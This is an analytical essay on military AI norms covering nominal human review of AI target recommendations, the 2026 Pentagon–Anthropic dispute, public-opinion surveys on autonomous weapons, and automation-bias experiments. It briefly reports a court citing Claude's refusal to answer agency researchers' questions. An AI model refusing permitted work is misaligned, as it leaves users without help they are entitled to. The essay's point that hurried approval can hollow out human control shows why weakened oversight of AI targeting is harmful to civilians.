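The software may have made 100 wrong recommendations, of which officers caught 90, or only ten, of which they caught none. Ten errors got through in either case and the public record is the same, so readers cannot tell from it whether human review prevented 90% of the errors or none.

An army could settle whether human review is thorough by giving an auditor its figures for the software's recommendations, rejections and review times. It could reasonably refuse, because an enemy could use such data to learn what the software fails to recognise, but it may also want to hide poor review. Without the figures, the public has to choose between officials who say that review is thorough and anonymous officers who say it is not, so its judgement depends partly on how much it trusts the army.

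### How practice can change a norm

In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, norms start with people who propose a rule, as Dunant did for medical staff. The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022) that armed forces can also create norms through what they repeatedly do, without anyone proposing a rule.

Their main evidence is air defence. As aircraft and missiles became faster, engineers automated more of their detection and tracking. The operator's job shrank to watching a screen and stepping in if something seemed wrong, often with seconds to act and little idea how the system had reached its conclusion. Armies trained people to work this way, and it became standard practice. Diplomats began to discuss meaningful human control of weapons only much later, when their governments already had a reason to define it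 loosely enough that the systems they owned would meet the definition.

The same could happen with target recommendations. If officers in several wars approve targets after a brief look, and their superiors count each approval as a human decision, "human control" may come to mean just a brief look. States could then go on endorsing human control even as officers exercised little judgment over targets. *Beyond Killer Robots* similarly warns that time pressure can make oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice".

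However, repeating a practice is not enough to make it a norm, just as frequent speeding does not abolish the speed limit. Israel's army denied that its analysts had approved targets in seconds, rather than arguing that seconds were enough. This suggests it still recognised an expectation of proper review, as the United States did with the norm against landmines. Bode and Huelss's argument would be much stronger for decision-support systems if armies began to openly defend very short reviews.

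Defenders of current practice reply that the law still applies to every strike, including those suggested by software. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible steps to verify the target, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Commanders are responsible for unlawful attacks they order, and can also be criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that subordinates were committing war crimes and did nothing. Kahn and colleagues likewise attribute over-reliance on decision-support systems mainly to human error, except where an army's procedures tell operators to follow the systems' advice uncritically.

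AI has not created a legal vacuum, but lawyers judge what is "feasible" or "reasonable" partly by what competent armies do. If those armies all review targets in a minute, a minute starts to look reasonable, so practice can lower the legal standard without anyone amending the law. Command responsibility also covers only crimes, and an officer who honestly believes a wrong AI recommendation has often not committed one, so civilians may die without anyone being criminally liable.

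### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

AI companies set some rules on military AI in their terms of supply. The Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, had a dispute over such terms in 2026.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

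In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets alone. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and said he had offered to help make them more reliable. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind, because the government may legally buy records that AI can combine into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic also said that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two prohibitions concerned only broad areas of use.

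The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also feared that the company might disable or alter its model during a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a milder case for the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He wrote that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the armed forces face uncertainty if the supplier of an essential tool keeps control over how it is lawfully used.

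Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, Fox News reported. If that was true, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about whether a company could hold it to those limits.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to exclude the company as a security risk or to compel it to supply Claude under a law meant for essential goods. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The government normally uses this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

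The Pentagon still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an article reposted on the partisan site Freedom Bunker.

Two courts then reached opposite results. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The judge found that the company could not access or change a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. She also noted that a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic to say "we are very close here".

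In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority required only a reasonable fear that Claude might fail in an operation. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refused to send unprotected staff into a war zone would now also count as a risk.

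The California ruling still blocks one designation, but the other remains in force. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" and still considered Anthropic a risk.

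The dispute suggests that one company's rules are a weak restraint on a government that objects to them. Anthropic could not detect a violation, and Hegseth told its leaders that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. In theory, a norm works partly because breaking it has bad consequences, but here the company that insisted on the norm suffered them. Companies can also drop their own rules, as Google, Meta and OpenAI have all done with their earlier bans on military use of their models, according to the Belfer Center. There is also a fair democratic objection to letting executives set limits on an elected government, since the next executive might set worse ones.

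Still, the dispute pushed the Pentagon to say publicly that it wanted neither forbidden use, and critics can quote that statement later. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did retired senior officers, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If engineers at several rival companies shared a rule, the Pentagon would find it harder to avoid that rule by changing supplier. Nobody outside the government knows whether it would have used Claude for the forbidden purposes without Anthropic's two clauses.

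### Teaching civilian developers about risks to peace

Many people whose work ends up in military systems trained as civilian engineers, and may never have discussed war in a computer science class. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), recommends that professors use technical classes to discuss how students' research could be misused and what technical steps students could take in response. A student building software that tracks cyclists in traffic, for example, might ask how easily someone could make it track people for a drone. The three researchers have published a handbook of such exercises through the United Nations.

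They also want the profession to reward this kind of thinking. Paper reviewers could ask about harmful uses, and universities could consider responsible practice when promoting staff. Governments could encourage universities to make the subject a core part of AI courses, and give small companies practical guidance. Small companies told the researchers that addressing military or other harmful uses of their products was rarely a top priority, and that they felt much less equipped to do so than the largest AI firms. Most available teaching material is in English, and little of it mentions international peace except in connection with weapons.

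Boulanin and colleagues drew on workshops, roundtables and more than 200 experts, so they have a good idea of what developers lack. They did not test whether such teaching changes what developers later build. They also conclude that self-governance will not be enough because managing these risks is a collective action problem. If an engineer turns down a project, a rival may take it, so governments would have to set minimum standards for everyone.

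More awareness does not necessarily lead to less military AI, either. After Russia invaded Ukraine, several European governments became less worried about turning civilian technology into weapons, because Ukraine was using modified commercial products to defend itself. Germany began to reconsider the "civil clauses" that keep some of its universities out of military research. A student who took the recommended course might refuse to work on targeting software, or might decide to write it for Ukraine as the best way to protect peace.

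## What surveys show about public attitudes to military AI

Learning about military AI could turn ordinary citizens, like engineering students, against it or in favour of it. Public education can restrain a government only if people learn something about the technology, want limits on it as a result, and then care enough to protest or change their vote, and if political leaders respond.

Only some people who watch a documentary change their minds, and fewer still vote on the issue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 voters watch a documentary about autonomous weapons, and that a month later it has made 200 of them more opposed to the weapons and 120 more supportive. If one in twenty of those 320 would vote on the issue, the documentary produces ten votes for restraint and six against, a net gain of four.

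Researchers know much more about people's attitudes, which surveys can measure, than about how many people would act on them or whether leaders would notice.

### Six uses of AI in nine countries

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots*. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

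Three of the uses were non-lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. In the other three, which involved lethal force, AI identified possible targets for air strikes, suggested attack options during a battle, or ran a defence system that found and destroyed enemy units "without human intervention". The survey also asked how much people agreed with several statements about autonomous weapons, again from 1 to 7. The table gives average answers to three of the questions.

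| Country | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI destroys enemy units without human intervention | "Machines should never decide on life and death without human control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
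| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Fully autonomous lethal force got the lowest rating of the six uses in every country, but its average rating still indicated mild acceptance in most of them. Only the British average was below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. (*Beyond Killer Robots* incorrectly gives the midpoint as 3.5.) Opinions varied widely within countries, so many people may firmly object even where the average is near the midpoint.

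The last two columns are hard to reconcile. Spaniards agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions alone (6.09), yet they rated a machine that does so fairly acceptable (4.87). Some may have made an exception because the question described a *defence* system. Others may agree with the principle only until they face a situation where following it would mean giving something up. The researchers expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition.

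People in all nine countries were fairly comfortable with AI that identifies targets, as Lavender and Maven do, but they were not told how often the software was wrong or how long an officer would spend checking each target. A person who gave this use a 5 might give it a 2 after reading that analysts spent 20 seconds on each name.

In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People who gave no rating tended to be older, female and less educated, and more opposed in principle to lethal autonomy, so the averages probably overstate support a little. The survey also did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons.

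### Who supports military AI

The researchers next estimated which traits predicted support for the six uses combined, controlling for the other traits they had measured. The strongest predictor was a belief that AI benefits society, for example by helping the economy grow or helping governments manage crises. People who scored one point higher on this belief rated military AI 0.45 points higher on average. The next strongest predictor was hawkishness, or willingness to accept military force, where a one-point increase went with a rating 0.17 points higher.

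Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to the combined rating (−0.01 per point). This makes sense because five of the six uses either do not kill anyone or leave the decision to a person. Principled opposition clearly mattered when the autonomous lethal system was analysed separately. People who were one standard deviation (a measure of how much answers typically vary) more opposed rated that system 0.17 points lower. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves somewhat less confidence. Even for this system, perceived benefits were more strongly associated with the rating, with a difference of one standard deviation corresponding to 0.74 points.

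If these relationships are causal, people's experience of AI at work and at home may affect their views of military AI more than a lesson on autonomous weapons would. Someone whose chatbot helps with tax forms might come to trust an army's software too, although the two have little in common.

### Why more worry might not bring more restraint

Teaching the public about the risks of AI may not reduce support for its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, contrary to the paper's hypothesis. Each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support.

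One possible reason is fear of falling behind. A person who thinks AI is dangerous may still conclude that her own country needs it because hostile countries will use it. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, support was higher among people who distrusted Russia more, which fits this explanation, but only by about 0.05 points for each point of distrust.

An experiment gives this explanation better support. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) surveyed 2,500 Americans and told some that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. That information increased support for the weapons. A documentary about the dangers of military AI would probably mention Chinese or Russian programmes, so it could easily have the same effect. This is also a problem for Kritski and Almeida's hope that fear of military AI will build support for arms control.

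Other explanations don't involve rivals. Someone who sees AI as powerful may expect both great benefits and great harm from it. Some people also tend to agree with survey statements whatever their content. They would give high ratings to both AI's benefits and its risks, and might also rate military AI favorably, so these answers would be correlated even if none influenced another.

The risks in the survey were also mostly civilian: unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters, and threats to humanity's existence. A lesson about a more specific danger, such as an early-warning system mistaking a civilian rocket for a nuclear missile, might reduce support for automating nuclear warning even if general worry about AI does not.

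Support for military AI was also higher among people with more confidence in the international rules-based order, again by 0.10 points for each point of confidence. The researchers had expected people who think the rules work to feel less need for military AI. Perhaps such people trust the rules to keep the technology in check. DiGiuseppe and colleagues found that competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Many people may therefore want their country to have these weapons and also want an agreement to limit them. A government in the assurance game has a similar preference, since it would rather restrain itself as long as others do too.

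The nine-country survey cannot show which explanation is right, because it questioned each person only once. In an invented example with two groups of equal size, people who follow AI news rate AI's risks at 6 and their support for military AI at 5.2, while people who do not follow it rate them at 4 and 5.0. Across both groups, each extra point of perceived risk goes with 0.10 points more support, as in the survey. But if following the news causes both differences, a lesson that raised the second group's risk rating to 6 would leave its support at 5.0.

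The experiments on autonomous weapons mostly test how people respond immediately to a sentence or two of information in the survey itself. To measure the effect of education, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group and compare it with an untaught group some months later.

### Carpenter and Horowitz on the public conscience

Such experiments grew out of a dispute about international law. In 2012 Human Rights Watch argued for a ban on autonomous weapons partly by citing the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule exists. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this claim in a 2013 survey of Americans and found that about 55% opposed the weapons. She asked people how they felt without describing a specific situation, and invited them to explain their answers in their own words.

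In 2016 Michael Horowitz repeated a version of an earlier survey question about autonomous weapons. When he gave no extra information, 48% of respondents opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Opposition was weaker when he told other respondents that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that opposition depended on the context and that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience.

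Carpenter replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had led people towards the answer. She said he had described only advantages, presented these possibilities as facts, and not tested how people responded to hearing about dead civilians or malfunctioning robots. She also argued that people can depart from a moral belief under pressure without giving it up. In polls about torture, for example, some people changed their answers when told that torture would stop a bomb, but most Americans still opposed it.

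Carpenter is right that a question without added information better measures what people think before a debate begins. But a government that wants autonomous weapons will tell its citizens that they save soldiers' lives, so Horowitz's method is a better guide to whether opposition would survive that argument. A fair test would include both sides' arguments, since campaigners would be making theirs too.

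She also found that supporters mostly wanted to protect their own forces, and few said that the weapons would spare civilians. Opponents tended to cite moral principles along with practical fears. This difference gives some support to her view that the public *conscience* favours caution, even if public opinion is divided.

### Errors, responsibility and dignity

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested three common objections to autonomous weapons: that they make mistakes, that nobody can be held responsible for what they do, and that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force fighting the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. Its commander could strike a suspected training camp with a drone flown by a human pilot or with one that chose its own target, and respondents had to say which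 they preferred.

Only 7% of those given no information about errors chose the autonomous drone. The share was about 13% in a second group, which read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and about 61% in a third, which read that the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to make this mistake. The 13% and 61% are calculated from the reported odds ratios, which were 2 between the first and second groups and about 10 between the second and third.

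A larger advantage in accuracy made little further difference. By the same calculation, about a third of people still preferred the human pilot when the autonomous drone was much less likely to hit civilians. Accuracy was probably not their main concern, unless they did not believe the figures.

The doubling in the second group suggests that some people had assumed the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. The researchers confirmed this with another 300 Americans, who on average put the chance of hitting the wrong target at around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Most people in the original group who chose the human pilot without being given any information also gave reasons related to errors.

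Carpenter's criticism of one-sided information still partly applies, because no group read that the autonomous drone was *more* likely to hit civilians. But 93% already opposed the drone, so reading this could not have increased opposition much.

Accountability mattered less. Telling people that officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing did not significantly increase support for the autonomous drone. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by such a drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. People rarely mentioned accountability when they explained their choice, although lawyers and diplomats discuss it at length.

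Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigns use the dignity argument, partly because it would still hold as the technology improved. Rosendorf and colleagues questioned 836 of their original respondents again a month later and found that those more concerned about dignity had been less likely to choose the autonomous drone. But many of them seemed willing to set this concern aside when the piloted drone was even slightly more likely to kill civilians. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference between the drones in terms of dignity, though 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing.

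Campaigners may therefore do better to say that a person should make the decision than to use the word "dignity". But the measure of concern may partly have captured views on punishment, because one of its three questions asked whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity and another was about an automated execution machine in a prison.

Moral objections were more prominent in an older poll, a 2020 Ipsos survey in several countries. Among opponents of autonomous weapons, 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line, while 42% worried about malfunctions. Ipsos showed respondents these reasons, and people may agree with a moral statement that they would not have thought of themselves.

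A lesson that stresses machine errors could persuade many people today, but it would become less persuasive if the machines improved, or if a government merely claimed they had, since armed forces hold the records needed to check the claim. The three researchers therefore recommend combining arguments about accidents and morality.

Their scenario might have made autonomous weapons look unusually acceptable, because few people sympathise with terrorists. The same researchers and Anja Dahlmann later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which the enemy was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the type of enemy made no significant difference, and information about targeting errors had similar effects in all four countries. Chinese respondents were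 the most supportive, and they were nearly the most supportive in the nine-country survey too.

### Moral convictions and weapon taboos

Moral opposition to a weapon can still depend on what the weapon does. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) classifies people's reasoning by whether it involves a moral conviction and whether it concerns the weapon itself or its effects. For example, someone who believes that a machine must never kill a person has a moral objection to the weapon itself. Another person might think the weapon is wrong because it will kill more civilians, and could change his mind if it turned out not to. A third might have no moral objection but doubt that the weapon is worth the money.

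In two surveys of Americans, moral convictions about autonomous weapons were common, but opponents reasoned in different ways and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. This helps reconcile Carpenter's findings with the drone experiment, because many people oppose autonomous weapons for moral reasons, and some of those reasons would count in favour of the weapons if they spared civilians.

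Education would more easily produce lasting restraint if people rejected a weapon whatever its results. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) looked for this kind of aversion to six other types of weapon. They used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of an option to measure how much each one matters. In January 2023, 1,046 Americans read about a conflict in which Japan faced China and Russia. Each compared ten pairs of possible American strikes on a weapons factory. The strikes differed in the type of weapon, the target country, the chance of success (65% or 95%) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount").

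The table shows how much each change affected approval on a five-point scale, with everything else held equal.

| Change in the strike | Change in approval |
|---|---|
| From conventional to cyber weapons | +0.06 |
| From conventional to cluster munitions | −0.24 |
| From conventional to chemical weapons | −0.73 |
| From conventional to biological weapons | −0.76 |
| From conventional to nuclear weapons | −0.91 |
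| From "some" to "a massive amount" of deaths | −0.57 |
| From 65% to 95% chance of success | +0.18 |

In Allison and colleagues' figures, switching to nuclear weapons reduced approval more than raising deaths from "some" to "a massive amount", although the researchers describe the number of deaths as the strongest influence. When people had to choose between a nuclear strike that was likely to succeed and a non-nuclear one that was less likely to, 76% chose the non-nuclear one. Earlier experiments had found Americans more willing to use nuclear weapons, perhaps because those experiments offered only one alternative.

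People can therefore object strongly to a weapon because of what it is. The experiment did not include autonomous weapons, but the drone study suggests that people object to them less firmly, since a small advantage in accuracy was enough to persuade most people. The two studies' designs differ too much for an exact comparison. Decades of photographs, films and drills also shaped the reputation of nuclear weapons, and a school lesson or a television documentary could hardly reproduce their effect.

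A treaty banning a weapon does not necessarily create public revulsion toward it. More than a hundred states have banned cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, though the United States has not. Fewer than a third of the Americans in the study strongly supported a ban on them, while more than two-thirds strongly supported bans on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

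### Whether people care enough to act

Public attitudes put pressure on a government only if people think about the issue and give it weight when they act. The surveys above measured what people thought of a weapon, but not what they would give up to stop it. A voter who dislikes autonomous weapons may still choose a candidate because of food prices or health care.

A small group of voters who care strongly about an issue can affect an election more than a larger, less committed group. In an invented example, 60% of voters oppose autonomous weapons, but only one in fifty of them would change their vote over the issue. Another 30% support the weapons, perhaps because they live near a drone factory or a military base, and one in ten of them would change their vote. A government that banned the weapons could gain 1.2% of the vote and lose 3%, so a poll that finds majority opposition may not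 worry a minister.

Many French respondents could not rate any use of military AI, which suggests that the public there pays little attention to the issue. *Beyond Killer Robots* points out that most people encounter military AI only indirectly, so they fall back on their general views of AI or war. It describes public opinion as conditionally permissive, meaning that people leave governments fairly free to use military AI but are uneasy about fully autonomous killing.

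Events can draw public attention to a risk much faster than education does. In December 2022, after Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine, 69% of Americans said they were anxious about a possible nuclear war. Education might matter most at such moments, by giving frightened people something specific to ask for. After a near miss, people who already know what a crisis hotline does may demand one rather than only more weapons.

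How campaigners and governments frame an issue also affects which concerns people have about it. The phrase "killer robots" draws attention to machines that kill without human permission, which already cause the most public unease, but it does little to make people question decision-support systems. To raise concern about those systems, campaigners would have to explain why a person's hurried approval might not be much better than none.

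Governments can also present the same drone as a way to save soldiers, save civilians or keep up with China, and the experiments suggest that each of these frames would increase support. The wording of poll questions can have the same effect. Carpenter cites work by the political scientist Sarah Kreps, which found that polls inflated support for American drone strikes by assuming in their questions that the strikes were legal and effective. Support fell when the questions left out those assumptions, and fell further when they allowed for civilian casualties.

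### Whether leaders respond

Allison and colleagues cite three experiments suggesting that leaders pay attention to public opinion on the use of force. Chu and Recchia (2022) found that seeing opinion polls changed British MPs' views on an international issue. Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that public resistance made military officers warier of recommending force, and Smetana and colleagues (2025) found that public preferences can affect policymakers' willingness to support using nuclear weapons.

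None of these findings concerns AI. The researchers also made sure that the leaders knew what the public wanted, which is the hardest part in ordinary politics. A defence minister may never see a poll on autonomous weapons, or may see one and decide that voters will have forgotten the subject by the next election.

There is little sign of a strong link between public attitudes and the commitments states make. Finns and Americans rated fully autonomous lethal force almost identically, at 4.22 and 4.31, yet Finland endorsed the A Coruña document and the United States did not. Spaniards were the most accepting of the European publics surveyed, but their government hosted the summit. Comparisons of averages between countries are only approximate, and three countries are too few to prove much, but alliances and the party in power seem to explain these decisions better than public attitudes do.

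Leaders can also shape public opinion. When the Biden administration decided to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, more Democrats came to support the decision than oppose it, while most Republicans opposed it, although members of both parties had previously supported arming Ukraine. Many people may have judged the weapon by their view of the president. If so, public education about military AI would have to compete with party loyalty.

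Voters can only punish a government for what they find out about. They would probably learn that their government had bought an autonomous drone, because the purchase would appear in budgets and manufacturers' advertisements. They would be much less likely to learn that officers had cut the time for checking targets from half an hour to a minute. Public opinion is therefore better suited to stopping a purchase than to supervising how an army uses what it already has.

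Public opinion might also make a government's promises more believable abroad. If voters would punish a president for automating nuclear launch decisions, a rival has some reason to trust the president's promise not to do it. But the rival would have to believe that voters would stay opposed. It might doubt this, because in experiments many Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons when told that other countries were developing them, and their own government could tell them so at any time.

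## Experiments on training the people who use military AI

Voters rarely find out what an officer does when an AI system recommends a target, so the officer's judgement matters more then than public opinion. Under the Political Declaration, states should train such officers against automation bias. Researchers can partly test whether this training works by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

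### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a test of this kind with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to judge from the wings and tail of a pictured aircraft whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right.

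Ten test rounds followed. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and the pictures partly or completely hid some of the aircraft's features. They then received advice from a supposed team member, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. Participants could then keep or change their first answer. In a few control rounds, they got no advice and could not change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of how well tested the adviser supposedly was.

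Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI using a short quiz and questions about programming, AI products and how much the person had heard about AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for people with the most.

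The researchers see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If so, a one-hour briefing on AI could make an officer more likely to follow bad advice, and correcting this would take a longer course.

But about half the advice was right, so a person who changed their answer after misidentifying an aircraft could be using the adviser well. Among people who had done badly during practice, the accuracy of the changes they made after AI advice rose with their background in AI, from around 50% to nearly 70%. This is better evidence than the fall in switching that knowledge helps.

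Horowitz and Kahn also measured people's background in AI rather than assigning it. People who know a lot about AI may differ from others in many ways, and the sample included few of them. Only 25 of about 9,000 participants got full marks on both quiz questions. The experiment did not test short courses, though the curve is a good reason to worry about them.

Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every round wrong. An army might therefore reduce officers' over-reliance on AI by teaching them to recognise aircraft, even if the training doesn't cover AI.

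### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains officers for the US Army. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment, run in 2022, who had attended university and were no older than 25. They looked for errors only in the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

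| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all easier trials analysed) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate, trials with wrong advice only) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice (share of all easier trials analysed) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows differ mainly because the second includes trials with correct advice, where nobody could make this error. About half the trials had wrong advice, so doubling the second row's figures gives 7.8% and 18.0%, which are close to the adjusted estimates. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

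The last row is harder to trust. If only half the trials had correct advice, rejecting it in 45% of *all* trials would mean rejecting it about nine times out of ten. More likely, many people had already answered correctly and kept their answer when the AI agreed, and the analysis counted this as rejection. The number of trials fits this explanation. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of them, there should be about 519 trials with advice, and the analysis includes 516. Kahn and colleagues say they selected cases where the AI contradicted the first answer, but that should have left far fewer. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's first answer. So it is unclear whether cadets are as prone to algorithm aversion as civilians.

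The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, but it does not prove that training works, because West Point selects its students and they choose a career in which they expect to use such systems. The public sample came from nine countries and was 43% male, while the cadets were 72% male. The public also took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay matters little because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is true of people's first answers, but their willingness to change those answers on an algorithm's advice may have shifted since 2022.

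The cadets also did much better in the practice rounds, and someone who recognises an aircraft needs less advice. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, though five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The same regression is a reason to doubt that lessons about AI protected the cadets. They scored much higher than the public on AI background (0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). But across the two groups, people with more background were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice once the regression controlled for being a cadet. The regression tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier experiment. If it did not, the cadets' advantage must have come from something else, such as general military training, selection, or taking the test more seriously.

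One result does suggest good calibration. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference. For civilians of the same age, the description of testing made almost no difference. Officers are right to ask how well a system has been tested, although in this experiment the answer had no bearing on whether the advice was correct.

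Neither experiment tested errors of omission, such as missing an attack because the system raised no alarm. Both gave people only ten rounds, with advice that was often wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer whose software has been right every day for six months may therefore be less alert than a cadet who has just started using it.

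### Soldiers who distrust the machine

Experiments with other armed forces suggest that soldiers may give AI advice too little weight. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested how a close replica of a real targeting system affected 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

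*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no sign of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

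The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that Israeli officers approved Lavender's suggestions in about 20 seconds, but both could be true because volunteers in an experiment do not have hundreds of names waiting. Preferring a human source is an error only if the software is at least as reliable.

It also matters whether the extra information helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones or only made them approve more strikes of every kind. Kahn and colleagues cite another review, by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations could increase misplaced trust if they were too simple or too demanding. The methods that worked best made people check the advice for themselves.

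Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in Australia for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each trainee watched twelve short films in the role of an operator whose remotely controlled gun protected a patrol. A stranger appeared, perhaps with a rifle or a camera, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. In some films, people and objects had labels like those an AI system might add, and some of the labels were wrong.

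The labels, whether right or wrong, made no significant difference to the trainees' decisions. Correct labels could have prevented many mistakes, because in one set of films the trainees made the right decision far less often when the stranger held a camera. The trainees seem to have relied on what they saw themselves. But with only 81 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Dobos and colleagues had told all the trainees that the labels might be wrong. This warning, which is about the simplest training an army could give, may have led the trainees to ignore the labels altogether. The experiment cannot show whether it did, because no group went without the warning.

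Ignoring correct information from a machine can be fatal. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

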